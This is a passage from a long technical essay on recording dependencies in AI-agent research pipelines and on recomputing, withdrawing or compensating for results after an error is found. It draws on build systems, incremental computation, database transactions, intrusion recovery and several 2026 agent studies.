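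The other two systems scored lower, even though their files often contained the evidence. In one, the altered report gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true number was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. In the other, the altered report left out a warning that the researchers had used the same data to choose and evaluate a model. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

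The record also helped people. In a small study, Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour each to find errors planted in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and one of the 21 problems they reported matched a planted error. The other four also had an AI auditor connected to the full record, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported did.

These tests show that a good record helps an auditor find where a report departs from it, but not that an auditor would notice an error in the record itself. If the faulty script L had labeled the data for one of these projects, the paper and the record would agree, and both would be wrong. Other evidence is also limited. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries for agent records and found none that tests the whole chain from sources to conclusions.

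### Changing an input to see what depends on it

A log shows only which inputs might have affected an agent's work. One way to test whether an input did is to change it and run the agent again. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, did this with errors from faulty graphics processors, which sometimes produce wrong numbers without warning. They saved the correct and faulty outputs of the same calculation and gave one or the other to biomedical research agents running on working hardware. They then tested whether restoring the correct values also restored the agents' actions.

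In one set of experiments, two small language models judged scientific claims by searching for papers, reading them and citing sentences. Faulty numbers changed the search scores. In seven combinations of a faulty output and a claim, this changed the evidence the agent cited in each of eight repeated batches, but not its verdict. Restoring all the correct scores brought back the original evidence every time. One claim was about a mechanism in the death of nerve cells. With the correct scores, one model cited a sentence about cells breaking down their own parts, and with the faulty scores it cited a sentence about sensing the size of microbes. Neither sentence supported the claim, although the verdict of "support" was correct both times.

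A check that compared only the verdicts would therefore have found nothing that depended on the faulty numbers. That mistake might be harmless if nobody uses anything except the verdict, but another agent could build on the cited sentences.

The seven combinations cover only two claims, and the researchers had picked their cases because the search results had changed. In a series without that selection, the faulty scores changed the citations in 5 of 382 comparisons, while repeating a run with correct scores changed them in 8. Agents vary so much between identical runs that a single rerun often can't show whether an input mattered. Removing inputs one at a time also fails when they can replace each other. C1 survives the removal of E1 alone or E2 alone, so this test would suggest that it needs neither.

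In the second set of experiments, on drug safety, a prediction model scored 2,009 compounds for how likely they were to block hERG, a channel in heart cells. Blocking this channel can make a drug dangerous. An agent then picked the 402 highest-scoring compounds for measurement, and in a separate task decided which of the 2,009 to test and which to let through untested. Faulty scores changed its decisions in 39 of 102 runs. Replacing the faulty file with a correct one after the agent had read it recovered none of the 39, but returning the agent to its saved state from before it read the file and then giving it correct scores recovered all of them.

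The failed repair shows a gap in a graph that contains only files. The agent's decision depended on the prediction file, but also on the agent's context and on files it had derived from the predictions. The context and the derived files still held the old values. A team that replaced the prediction file and saw that every arrow now started from correct data could easily conclude that it had fixed the problem.

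Another kind of dependency is easy to miss. Two compounds whose own scores had not changed entered the list of 402 because other compounds' scores had fallen. Whether a compound makes a list of the highest scorers depends on every score in the set, so a graph with only one arrow to each compound's place on the list, from its own score, would be wrong even if it looked detailed.

The agents had followed their instructions. Yi and colleagues write that a complete record "preserves an incorrectly computed value as faithfully as a correct one," so they had to check the arithmetic separately to find which scores to replace.

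### Dependencies that no log shows

A team that has both declarations and a log can estimate how many dependencies are missing from both. Suppose an agent declares 80 real dependencies, the log contains 90, and 72 appear in both. The log then contains 72 of the 80 declared dependencies, or 90%. If it contains the same share of all dependencies, there are 90/0.9 = 100 in total. The two records together contain 80 + 90 − 72 = 98, so about two are missing. Before making this estimate, someone has to exclude log entries for material that the agent read but didn't depend on.

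This estimate works only if the two records miss things independently. Some dependencies are absent from both, and the estimate cannot count those.

A shared base model is perhaps the easiest of these dependencies to record, because a pipeline can log which model wrote each piece of code and judged each experiment. But this information is hard to use. If one model did all the work, everything depends on it, and discovering that it tends to make a certain mistake puts all the work in doubt without showing where the mistake occurred.

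Separate attempts by the same model can also agree for the wrong reason, because they share the model's habits. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A Design Space for Data Agents*, studied the ten best entries in a competition for agents that answer questions from collections of data. The winning entry had the same model vote over several rounds on which tables to use. In 5 of 33 tasks it left out a table that the reference solution used, and in two of those tasks the missing table got no votes in any of five rounds.

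Shared material has the same effect, but people can find it by checking a log. Six of the ten entries reused evidence from one attempt in the next, and two of the six kept no record of where it came from. The second-placed entry aimed for four matching answers by default, but its attempts used the same extracted tables, so all four answers could repeat an error in a table. Li and colleagues suggest going back to the shared source before generating more answers, and testing agents by planting known errors in such tables.

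A shared assumption is harder to record because nobody thinks of it as an input. In the invented example, E1 and E2 might both depend on the assumption that a model told to lie behaves like one that lies of its own accord. If that is false, both experiments may fail, and C1 would then lose its support even though it appears to have two separate sources of it. The team could have recorded the assumption as a required premise only if somebody had noticed it.

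Ideas that people and agents pick up by reading are even harder to track. The table in the first section lists E2 as using neither D nor P. But whoever designed E2 might have read a report on P, learned that lies about money were the easiest to detect, and chosen only conversations about money. No file passed from P to E2, and the designer may not remember the report.

Whether this matters depends on what the idea changed. If it only prompted the team to run E2, the experiment can still be sound even if the idea was wrong. If it determined which conversations went into E2, the bug in L may have biased the sample, and E2 is no longer independent evidence for C1. If the report persuaded another team not to run an experiment, the record has no result to link to the report.

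To look for these cases, which better logging won't find, a team can ask people who haven't read the earlier work to repeat an important experiment with a different base model and their own choice of materials. This is expensive, so it makes most sense for results that many others depend on. If the new result disagrees with the original, something in the design is wrong, but the team still has to work out which shared assumption or choice caused the difference.

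## Recomputing only what the correction changes

The team in the invented lie-detector example has fixed its labelling script, L, and withdrawn the results that depended on it. Now the team has to decide which steps to rerun. Suppose the steps take the following computing times, in hours on one machine.

| Step (all figures invented) | Machine hours |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the dataset, D | 1 |
| Retrain the detector, P | 10 |
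| Measure its score, S, again | 2 |
| Repeat the experiment, E1 | 40 |
| Retrain the model, M | 500 |

Redoing everything takes 553 hours. M is a small model here, and retraining a large one would cost far more.

Programmers have a similar problem when they change a large program. It may consist of thousands of files, and turning them all into working software can take hours, so programmers use a tool called a build system to work out which parts to redo.

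### Timestamps, hashes and traces

Make, a build system from the 1970s, reads a programmer's list of tasks, which gives the files each task needs and the file it produces. Make reruns a task if any of its input files has changed more recently than its output file. It orders the tasks so that each one's inputs are ready before it runs.

*Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) defines a build system as "minimal" if it runs each task at most once per build, and only if the task depends, directly or indirectly, on an input that has changed. Make is minimal, but minimality doesn't help with the lie detector. All five steps depend on L, so a minimal system could still take 553 hours.

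To do better, the system has to check whether each redone step's output has changed. Suppose a programmer adds a comment to a source file. The compiler, which translates source files into machine code, ignores comments, so it produces the same output as before. Make still redoes every step that depends on that output, because the output file has a new timestamp. A system that compares the contents of the files can skip those steps, which is called early cutoff.

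Mokhov and colleagues illustrate early cutoff with a number sequence in which each even number is followed by half its value, and each odd number by three times its value plus one. The sequence starting from 6 is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. If the starting number should have been 40, the corrected sequence begins 40, 20, 10. The third number is the same as before, so the rest must be too, and a computer can stop after two steps instead of eight.

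Comparing large files takes time, so build systems usually compare hashes, which are short codes computed from the files' contents. Identical files have the same hash, and different files almost never do. For each task, the system can store a trace, which holds the hash of the result and the hashes of everything the task read. Before it runs the task again, it brings the inputs up to date and compares their hashes with those in the trace. If they all match, it skips the task.

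Some systems store and share the results as well as the hashes, so that people can reuse each other's work. The bank Standard Chartered reported that this cut some builds from as much as two hours to about five seconds. Mokhov and colleagues found that it helped with only some changes to GHC, a compiler that takes about an hour to build from scratch. When a change didn't affect the finished programs, the build took three minutes. But GHC's build first produces a preliminary compiler and uses it to make the rest, so few stored results could be reused after a change to that compiler. In a research pipeline, a change to the base model or to a widely used labelling script would have the same effect.

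Sharing results also makes missing dependencies more dangerous. If everybody builds separately, each task runs at least once per person, so somebody may notice that the results differ. With a shared store, a task may run only once for everyone. AI agents that all reuse one stored result would likewise have nothing to compare it with.

### Thirteen hours instead of 553

In the lie-detector example, the team starts by rebuilding D, which takes an hour. If the bug had not affected any of the conversations in D, the new dataset would be identical to the old one and the team could stop there. But some labels change, so the team has to retrain P and measure S again, which brings the total to 13 hours.

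Training P on different labels changes its internal numbers, so a build system that compared the old and new files would redo E1 and M, even though they used only P's verdicts on particular transcripts. The team should therefore record the verdicts as separate results, with arrows from P to the verdicts and from the verdicts to E1 and M. Then it can run the new P on the same transcripts and compare the verdicts. Running a finished detector takes little compute, so the figures below leave it out.

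| Where P's verdicts change (invented) | Total machine hours |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 |
| Only on the transcripts in E1 | 53 |
| Only on the transcripts for M | 513 |
| On both | 553 |

If no verdict changes, early cutoff saves 540 hours. E1 becomes valid again without a rerun, and so does C2, the claim that needs both experiments.

This works only if the team kept the transcripts and the old verdicts. If it saved only E1's final averages, it has nothing to compare and must spend the 40 hours. The same goes for M. Text files take up little storage, so they are worth keeping even if the team is unlikely to need them.

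### Dependencies that appear during the run

Make must have every task's inputs listed before it runs any task. Mokhov and colleagues call dependencies that are known in advance static, and those that depend on values computed during the run dynamic. For example, a task might read a list of file names and pack those files into an archive. If another task writes the list, the archive's dependencies are unknown until that task finishes. Much of an AI agent's research also has dynamic dependencies, as when it searches for papers, chooses three from the results, and reads those.

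Spreadsheets have dynamic dependencies too. Excel's INDIRECT function looks up a cell whose name is stored in another cell. Excel cannot determine from the formula which cell that will be, so it recomputes every formula containing INDIRECT whenever it recalculates, even if nothing relevant has changed. If a formula turns out to need a cell that isn't up to date, Excel abandons the formula, updates the cell and starts the formula again later. Shake, a build system that Mitchell developed, instead pauses the task, updates the input and continues from where it stopped. Restarting often takes only a small part of the time needed to build software, but an agent six hours into an experiment would be much better off pausing.

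Umut Acar and other computer scientists have applied the same idea within individual programs and call it self-adjusting computation. As the program runs, it records which calculations read which values. When an input changes, it repeats only the calculations that the change affects. If one item in a sorted list of n items changes, the program can correct the order in time proportional to log n. For a million items, that is about 20 steps, compared with about 20 million for sorting from scratch.

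Some of these programs also pass on the size of a change, such as "up by 1", instead of the new value. If L mislabeled 12 of 10,000 conversations, a program could correct the count of deceptive ones with 12 adjustments, without going through the other 9,988. A trained detector usually can't be corrected this way.

Acar's original method updates everything affected as soon as an input changes. Adapton, a system Matthew Hammer and colleagues introduced in 2014, waits to update a result until somebody asks for it. When an input changes, Adapton marks the results downstream as "dirty", which takes little time. When somebody asks for a dirty result, it first checks that result's inputs, and if they are unchanged, it removes the mark without recomputing the result.

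Waiting to recompute suits research that takes a long time to redo. The team can invalidate M at once and put off the 500 hours of recomputing until somebody wants to use M again. If a newer model replaces M first, the team never has to redo the work. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that saves work in a similar way when AI agents have acted on a false memory. It replays only the affected steps that matter for the agent's answer. The weakness of waiting is that people who already have a copy of M may never ask for a new one.

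### When the same step gives different text

Most build systems work best when a task gives the same output every time it runs on the same inputs, but language models often give different outputs. If a model summarizes the same experiment twice, the wording will probably differ, and so will the hash. A pipeline that compared hashes would treat every reworded summary as a change and redo everything after it.

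The easiest way to avoid this is to keep the model's old text when its inputs haven't changed, rather than rerun the model. If an input has changed, the pipeline needs a looser test of whether the output is still the same. Shake already lets users define their own test, so two files can count as equal without being identical. The test could allow a tolerance for numbers. For text, a program could extract and compare the verdict, the figures and the cited sentences, or another model could judge whether the two versions make the same claims.

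The test has to cover everything that later work uses. Testing only the verdicts would have missed the changed citations in the experiments on faulty graphics processors.

The acceptable tolerance also depends on what the result is used for. Suppose P scored 0.81 and the rival detector 0.80. A corrected score of 0.795 for P would fall within even a 0.02 tolerance, but it would put P below the rival and reverse the reason for dropping the rival. By contrast, the squidpy correction cut a p-value by more than half without affecting a claim that only needed it to be below 0.05.

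Small changes can also add up. Suppose the tolerance is half a point, and ten corrections in a row each lower a score by 0.4 points. A pipeline that compares each score with the previous one will never trigger a rerun, although the total drop is four points. It should compare each new score with the one the later work used. Then the second correction brings the difference to 0.8 points and triggers one.

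Training is random too. If the team trained P twice on the same data with different random seeds, the two detectors would disagree on some transcripts. Mokhov and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a correct build by accepting a stored result if running the task again could have produced it. The team could retrain P a few times on the old dataset and measure what share of verdicts change by chance. If that share is 1%, and fixing L changes 1.1%, the bug seems to have had little effect overall. It could still have had a large effect on the kind of conversation that L mislabeled, so the team should also compare the verdicts on those conversations separately. Three extra training runs would take 30 hours, which is not much if they help the team avoid retraining M unnecessarily.

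Randomness can also leave a pipeline with mismatched results, which software engineers call a Frankenbuild. Mokhov and colleagues give the example of a report written from measurements of how a program spends its time, which differ on every run. Someone loses the measurements and takes new ones. The build system then checks that the program hasn't changed and fetches the old report from storage, even though it describes the lost measurements. An AI pipeline could easily do this by regenerating a table and keeping the old paragraph about it. To prevent this, the system has to check that the measurements, not just the program, are the same as when the report was written.

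### When a language model makes the repair

A build system repairs a result by rerunning a fixed program, so it gets the right answer if the program and its inputs are right. A language model asked to redo a result may get it wrong. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for AI assistants that keep notes about a person.

The researchers generated a year of emails, calendars, contacts and other records for each of 20 imaginary people. From these, an assistant derived 48 items about each person. Most were facts it could read directly from a record, such as the person's employer. Six depended on the person's own definitions. For example, an "important contact" might be anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The researchers then revised or deleted some records, or changed some definitions, and checked whether the assistant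 noticed and whether its new answer was right.

They combine the two steps in a formula. Let m be the share of changed items that the assistant fails to invalidate, r the share of the invalidated and re-derived items that it gets right, and a the share of the other changed items that are right anyway. The share of changed items that are right is then

(1 − m)r + ma.

An assistant scores r if it notices every change and a if it notices none. The gain from noticing a change is therefore r − a, which is close to zero if the repairs are no better than making no repair.

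This happened with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. The table shows how often it repaired the items that used a person's definitions, compared with a program that applied the definitions exactly.

| What changed | Model worked it out again | Exact program |
|---|---|---|
| Records revised | 16.3% right | 99.7% right |
| Records deleted | 11.8% | 100% |
| Definition changed | 6.7% | 100% |

After a definition changed, an assistant that didn't notice got 7.5% of these items right, while one that noticed and asked the model to try again got 6.7%. None of the four open-weight models repaired more than 25% of such items after any of the changes. On the plain facts, most of the models did about as well as the exact program.

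Stronger models came closer to the exact program. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 every relevant record in a structured form, and it repaired 91.8% of the definition items, compared with 97.3% for the exact program. With only a selection of the records, it repaired 50%. Reading all the relevant records took up to 44,357 tokens for a single item. Qwen repaired only 7.1% even with all of them, so missing evidence was not its main problem.

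A remedy that took less compute was to have the model write a program for each definition and run it whenever something changed. Even Qwen's programs recovered most of the benefit. When a definition changed, noticing the change raised the share of all changed items that were right from 45.0% to 70.4% with these programs, but only from 26.9% to 27.1% when Qwen worked out the answers itself. The programs also had faults, such as returning values from records that no longer existed.

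This is a good reason for a research pipeline to let agents write scripts for counting, filtering and calculating, and to keep those scripts. After a correction, the pipeline can rerun them instead of asking a model to redo the calculations. The evidence comes from synthetic records and definitions that fit in one sentence. The exact program also used the same rules as the answer key, so its results are an upper limit. Research steps that need judgement are harder to turn into scripts.

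*MemShift* also shows a problem with using citations as a record of dependencies. In one version, the assistant invalidated an item only when the records it had cited for that item changed. This version missed 16.9% of the items that needed updating, mostly because new records had become relevant. For example, the assistant's list of important contacts could not cite a meeting that took place after the list was written. Another version invalidated an item whenever anything new arrived in a source such as the calendar. It missed almost nothing, but it invalidated over 99% of the items that had not changed.

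When a task in a build system looks for a file that doesn't exist, the system records the absence as an input and reruns the task if somebody creates the file. A research agent could record its search terms in the same way and recheck its work when a new or corrected paper matches them.

### Choosing what to redo on a budget

Sometimes a team doesn't have the resources to redo even the necessary work. In 2016, researchers at Newcastle University started the ReComp project to decide which old results to recompute when the data behind them changed. Their test case was a program that helps doctors diagnose genetic diseases.

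The program takes a patient's suspected disease and about 25,000 variants (small differences in the patient's genes). It searches a database called OMIM for genes linked to the disease, and picks out the patient's variants on those genes. Then it looks up each one in another database, ClinVar, and labels it red for harmful, green for harmless or amber for uncertain. Both databases grow as geneticists learn more. One patient with Alzheimer's disease had a variant on PSEN2, a gene that researchers had loosely linked to the disease since the 1990s. ClinVar had no entry for that variant until 2015, so until then the program could only label it amber.

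When ClinVar changes, most patients' results stay the same. Missier, Cala and Wijaya (2016), in *The data, they are a-changin'*, use provenance records to find the rest. If the records show which variants the program checked for each patient, a computer can compare those variants with the changed entries and pick out the patients who might be affected. For those patients, the program can start from the ClinVar step if somebody saved the previous step's output. After a change to OMIM, the program has to start from the beginning because it uses OMIM first. If the records show only that the program used ClinVar, the team has to rerun the whole program for every patient.

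There may still be too many patients to rerun. Missier, Cała and Rathi (2016), in *Preserving the value of large scale data analytics over time*, treat the choice as a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag that can hold only so much weight. Let vᵢ be the expected impact of redoing result i, wᵢ its expected cost, and C the budget. Set aᵢ to 1 if the team redoes result i and to 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to

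maximize Σ vᵢaᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢaᵢ ≤ C.

For a diagnosis, the impact could be counted as 1 if it changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected impact is the chance of a change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital has 10 machine hours. Rerunning patient A's analysis takes 6 hours and has a 50% chance of changing the diagnosis. Patients B and C take 5 hours each, with chances of 40% and 35%. Choosing B and C uses all 10 hours and changes 0.75 diagnoses on average. Choosing A changes only 0.5, even though A has the highest chance per hour, because the 4 hours left over are too few to rerun B or C.

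Nobody knows a correction's impact until after the rerun. Missier and colleagues propose learning to estimate it from past runs, but they expect this to be hard and to need separate rules for each kind of analysis. They also note that saving every intermediate result can take up too much storage, because in some analyses these results are far larger than the original data. Waiting can also be worthwhile, since one rerun may deal with several changes to a database.

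The lie-detector team has an advantage here because it can find out whether E1 and M need redoing before rerunning either. After 11 hours, it has a new D and a new P and can compare verdicts. If E1 and M each had a 30% chance of needing a rerun, the whole correction would take 13 + 0.3 × 540 = 175 hours on average. But the team can't choose freely among the steps as the hospital can among its patients, because a new E1 is useless without a new P. When repairs depend on each other, choosing the best set becomes a graph problem, which one system for agents' memory solves by finding a minimum cut.

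A hospital may also keep using an old diagnosis that it lacks the resources to rerun, because the diagnosis was reasonable when it was made. But a result from a known bug should stay invalid until the team redoes it.

*EviGraph* (2026), a system of AI research agents, takes a stricter approach. The agent that plans repairs has instructions to fix the faulty item first and then regenerate everything that depends on it, in the order hypothesis, experiment, finding, claim, even if the old versions still look plausible. If the budget doesn't cover the whole group, the planner must report that the repair isn't feasible instead of producing a partial plan. This prevents a half-finished repair from mixing old and new results. But if the lie-detector team applied this rule to its whole cascade with a budget of 100 hours, the team would never start the repair, although 13 hours might be enough.

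### When the correction changes the plan

So far, the corrected work has had the same steps as the original, but in research one result often determines what people try next. The team used P in E1 because P had the better score. If the corrected score shows that the rival was better, the team would probably have used the rival instead. Repeating E1 with the corrected P would then give a sound result for an experiment the team might not have run.

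A build system can handle this if somebody has written the choice down as a rule, such as "use whichever detector scores higher". The choice is then a dynamic dependency, and the new scores automatically trigger an experiment with the rival. Without such a rule, nothing in the graph connects E1 to the rival, and the estimate of 553 hours leaves out the new experiment.

After an error is corrected, it seems better to keep each step of the old plan unless the recorded reason for it no longer holds. If an agent instead plans the research again from the point of the error, the language model may produce a different plan even if nothing has changed, and the team could replace good experiments for no reason. Keeping the old steps requires a record of why the team chose each experiment as well as what the experiment used.

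*ReTAC* (2026), a system that answers questions about the positions of objects in videos, has separate repair operations for repeating a step unchanged and for changing the plan. It must change the plan if the correction alters a step's operations, inputs or dependencies. When a later stage casts doubt on an earlier one, *ReTAC* first rechecks only the part in doubt and keeps the earlier result if the doubt proves unfounded.

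*Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Residual Agents, a larger system that applies similar ideas to quantum computing research. It was built to reproduce results from published papers. A planner divides the work into smaller tasks and draws a dependency graph of them. Agents called executors carry out each task once the tasks it depends on have passed a critic's check. If the critic finds a fault with a known fix, it sends the task back for repair. If the cause is unclear, three agents each propose an explanation and test it with a small experiment, and three critics vote on which explanation to follow.

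The tasks also share decisions about how to interpret the paper, which can be hard to settle. One paper measured how well a method separated two kinds of quantum state as random operations increasingly disturbed them. The description suggested a separate score for each level of disturbance, but the published code pooled each level with the ones before it. At the fourth level, the paper reported a score above 0.55, while three AI systems that scored each level separately got between 0.17 and 0.29. Human experts chose separate scores.

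If new evidence changes a shared decision of this kind, the system reopens every task that used it, including tasks that had already passed. The critic then rechecks each task, keeps the results that are still correct, and sends the others for repair or a new approach. Du and colleagues call this dependency-aware revalidation. The dependency graph normally stays the same, but if a task proves impossible, the critic can drop it, and the planner may then redraw the graph to save what it can of the rest.

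With early cutoff, a build system redoes a step and then checks whether the output has changed, whereas the critic checks first and has the work redone only if it finds a problem. Checking first avoids unnecessary reruns, which matters when a task takes hours. But if the critic overlooks an effect of the changed decision, it will keep a wrong result.

In tests on 59 papers, Residual Agents reproduced about 85% of the chosen results, at an average cost of $5.60 per paper. The same language model reproduced 68% when run in its developer's own agent software. The critic rejected more than half of the intermediate results, and 90% of the successful reproductions needed at least one correction. Du and colleagues did not measure revalidation separately in their main results, so the improvement could have come from the planner, the critic, or the lessons the system had stored from five earlier tasks.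 To find out what revalidation contributes, they could run the system with and without it, and fully redo a sample of the results the critic kept.

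## Undoing released results: rollback, withdrawal and compensation

While a team redoes its work, other people and agents may still be using the old results. A draft is easy to take back while only its maker has seen it. Once it is released, others can copy it, build on it or act on it, and the maker may not know who they are. Database engineers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s, because many people read and change the same records at once, and a change can fail after others have seen it.

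### Transactions and cascading aborts

A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as one. A bank transfer, for example, takes $100 from one account and adds it to another. If the computer crashes in between, the money has left the first account without reaching the second. To be able to undo a half-finished transfer, the database writes the old and new values to a log before it makes the changes. After a crash, it uses the log to restore the old values of any unfinished transaction. This is called a rollback, and a transaction that ends this way aborts. If all the changes succeed, the transaction commits, and the database then treats them as permanent.

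Rollback gets harder if another transaction reads a value before the one that wrote it has committed. In the invented lie-detector example, suppose a second agent trains a detector on the dataset, D, while the first agent is still rebuilding it, and a third agent then uses that detector in an experiment. If the first agent finds a fault and aborts, its version of D is discarded, so the second agent has to abort too, and then so does the third. This chain is called a cascading abort. The problem is worse if the third agent has already committed its experiment. Rolling the experiment back would break the rule that committed changes are permanent, but keeping it would leave a permanent result based on discarded data.

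Databases avoid these problems by controlling the schedule, the order in which transactions read, write and commit. Textbooks distinguish three kinds of safe schedule.

| Schedule | What a transaction has to wait for | What the wait prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | It can read uncommitted data, but can't commit until the transactions that wrote the data have committed | Permanent results based on discarded data |
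| Cascadeless | It can't read data until the transaction that wrote it has committed | Cascading aborts as well |
| Strict | It can't read or overwrite data until the transaction that wrote it has committed | Rollbacks that erase somebody else's change as well |

Rolling back a transaction can erase a later change if another transaction has overwritten the same value. Suppose one transaction changes a value from 3 to 5, and a second changes it to 9 before the first commits. If the first aborts, restoring the old value of 3 from the log erases the 9.

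### What it costs to wait

In a research pipeline, a result could commit once it has passed a check. Suppose a project has five consecutive steps. Each step takes a day, checking it takes half a day, and 5% of the checks find a fault. If every step waits for the check on the one before, the four waits add two days to the project. If each step starts as soon as the previous one finishes, while that one is being checked, a fault wastes half a day of work on the next step. Over four handovers, that comes to 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1 days on average. This leaves out the time to redo the faulty step, which the team has to do either way.

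Reading results before they are checked loses a twentieth as much time here as waiting does, but only if the agents can throw the wasted work away. An agent that has emailed a hospital or ordered materials can't do that, and one that has started a 500-hour training run may lose a lot of computing time. For ordinary work, it seems best to follow the recoverable schedule, which lets agents use unchecked results but not release anything based on them until the check is done. Agents should wait for the check before any expensive or irreversible step. Waiting also loses less time if they have other work to do in the meantime.

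Longer checks catch more errors, but they leave more time for errors to spread. Liu and Jajodia's *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance* describes this problem in databases under attack, where accurate detection usually takes a relatively long time. In research, a program can test a dataset's format in seconds, while independently repeating an experiment may take weeks. Few teams could hold back every result for that long, so some errors will be found only after release. The bug in the labelling script L, which the score S did not reveal, could easily be one of them.

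### Undoing one result and keeping the rest

The crudest way to undo a committed change is to restore a backup made before it, which also loses everything done since the backup. In 2002, Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu published a more selective method for databases in which an attacker had committed false transactions. It undoes the attacker's transactions and any legitimate ones that read the attacker's data, directly or through other transactions.

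Suppose a bad transaction changes x from 3 to 5. A second transaction reads x and sets y to twice that value. A third sets z to 7 without reading x or y, and a fourth sets x to 9 without reading it first. The repair has to undo the change to y but leave z alone. It should also leave x at 9, because the fourth transaction has already replaced the bad value with a good one. *ODAM*, by Luenam and Liu, turns the method into a tool that repairs commercial databases while they are running.

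Undoing the change to y removes a value that somebody had a good reason to set. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) addresses this problem with Retro, a system that reruns the affected work. Retro records what each program on a Linux computer reads and writes, and keeps regular snapshots of the files. After a break-in, the administrator identifies the attacker's first action. Retro restores the files that this action changed and reruns the legitimate actions that used them. If a rerun changes other files, Retro repeats the process for the actions that used those files.

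Like a build system with early cutoff, Retro skips rerunning an action if the part of the input that the action used is unchanged. In one test, where an attacker had changed the administrator's password, this reduced the number of processes, functions and files to repair from 724 to 7. When the attacker had instead replaced the program that handles logins, Retro had 880 items to repair with or without the shortcut, and it prompted the administrator to redo every affected login session by hand.

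Another test showed how a rerun can change things that were never wrong. The attacker had created an account called eve before the administrator created one for a real user, Alice. Linux gives each account a number. With eve gone, rerunning the command that created Alice's account would have given her a different number, and Retro would then have had to rerun everything she had done. The researchers changed the command so that it tried her old number first. A research pipeline should likewise try to reuse earlier random choices that the error didn't affect, such as which transcripts to hold back for testing.

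Keeping Retro's logs slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and used 4 GB of disk space a day. The most demanding workloads took about twice as long and produced 100–150 GB of logs a day. A 2-terabyte disk would hold more than a year of the website's logs, but only about two weeks of logs at the highest rate. When the disk is full, Retro deletes its oldest logs, and it can't directly repair an intrusion whose logs are gone.

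Retro removes a bad action, whereas the lie-detector team wants to replace the faulty L with a fixed version. Kim and colleagues suggested something similar for future work, applying a security patch retroactively and rerunning whatever it affects. Research results also spread between computers and organizations, and Retro doesn't cover that spread. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype that follows an intrusion from one machine to another.

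### When a step can't be erased

If a repair changes what a program would have shown on the screen, the user has already seen the original output, so Retro emails them a comparison of the old and new versions. This is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one that can't be undone. When a repair changes network traffic, Retro prompts a person to ignore the difference, send the data again or resolve the problem by hand. In tests on ten attacks, six repairs needed no help from the user. In two others, the user had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, Retro prompted the user to redo some work.

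Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out a general method for compensation in 1987. They wanted to keep transactions that last for hours or days from making everyone else wait for the data. Their solution, the saga, divides a long transaction into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. For each step Tᵢ that may need undoing, the programmer also writes a compensating action Cᵢ. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order.

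In research, an agent's saga might consist of publishing a dataset, booking laboratory time and emailing a preliminary finding to three other groups. The compensating actions would be to send a correction, cancel the booking and mark the dataset as withdrawn. Compensating actions can also fail, so it helps if the system can safely repeat them. Cancelling a booking twice is harmless, for example, but repeating a refund would return the money twice.

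Compensating actions vary widely in how much they restore. Course notes from the University of Washington give the examples of cancelling orders after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 and offering free credit monitoring after a data breach. Cancelling a trade puts both parties roughly where they were. Credit monitoring may help people notice fraud, but it can't make their data secret again.

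Garcia-Molina and Salem's system does not try to notify or undo transactions that have already used a step's output. A research saga therefore also needs a dependency graph to find the people and agents who used the withdrawn dataset. Any false belief that led an agent to act needs correcting too. In an example from He and Yu, an agent shuts down a healthy database because it wrongly believes the database has crashed. If an engineer restores the database but not the agent's memory, the agent shuts the database down again.

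### Correcting everything at once

A correction often changes many records, and somebody may read them before it is finished. Suppose the lie-detector team's program withdraws D, P and E1 but crashes before it reaches C2, the claim that needs both experiments. An agent that looks up C2 will find it still listed as valid and may build on it.

The ledger that Kumar and colleagues built avoids this by working on a private copy. It makes every change there, checks the copy, and then either replaces the official record or leaves it as it was. If Sₜ is the official record and Ŝ the changed copy, the rule is

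Sₜ₊₁ = Ŝ if Hₜ = b and every check passes; otherwise Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ.

Here b is the hash of the record when the program copied it, and Hₜ is the hash of the official record when the program tries to save. If they differ, someone else has changed the record since it was copied. Suppose one agent withdraws E1 while another withdraws E2, both from the same starting copy. If each saved its own version without comparing hashes, the second agent's save would restore E1. In 500 tests of such clashes, saving without the comparison always lost an update, whereas with it the program always reapplied the outdated change to the newer record and kept both updates.

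Kumar and colleagues also made the program fail at 11 different points while it was changing 11 files on a single computer, and it recovered correctly each time. But no program can make a journal, a collaborator and a hospital all switch to the corrected result at the same moment, so readers outside the pipeline will see a mix of old and corrected results for a while.

### A list of what people may use

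In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) tested how several of these methods work together. They placed automated scientific workflows inside a harness, software that controls what each workflow can do and which of its results people may use. The harness keeps a release list naming the exact version of each approved result. A file that isn't on the list doesn't count as released.

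If a version fails a mandatory check, the harness blocks it and everything that used it as an input. Other branches can continue. The harness can also invalidate a step and recompute it along with everything downstream. A build system does this when a file changes, but the harness can do it in response to evidence of an error, even if no file has changed. Before release, the harness rechecks everything each result depends on for altered files, outdated versions, failed checks and unresolved problems.

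The researchers used two workflows, each with one shared step followed by two branches of three steps. The first starts from a published table comparing 28 methods for finding genetic variants in DNA data. One branch averages the accuracy scores for different settings, and the other ranks all 28 methods. The second workflow simulates two epidemics with different transmission rates and reports figures such as the size and date of the peak.

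For each workflow, the researchers prepared five cases of each of six kinds:

- no fault
- a harmless change, such as different units
- an error in one branch that the mandatory checks miss
- an outdated input
- an error in the shared step, which affects both branches
- a notice of an error that arrives during the run or after release

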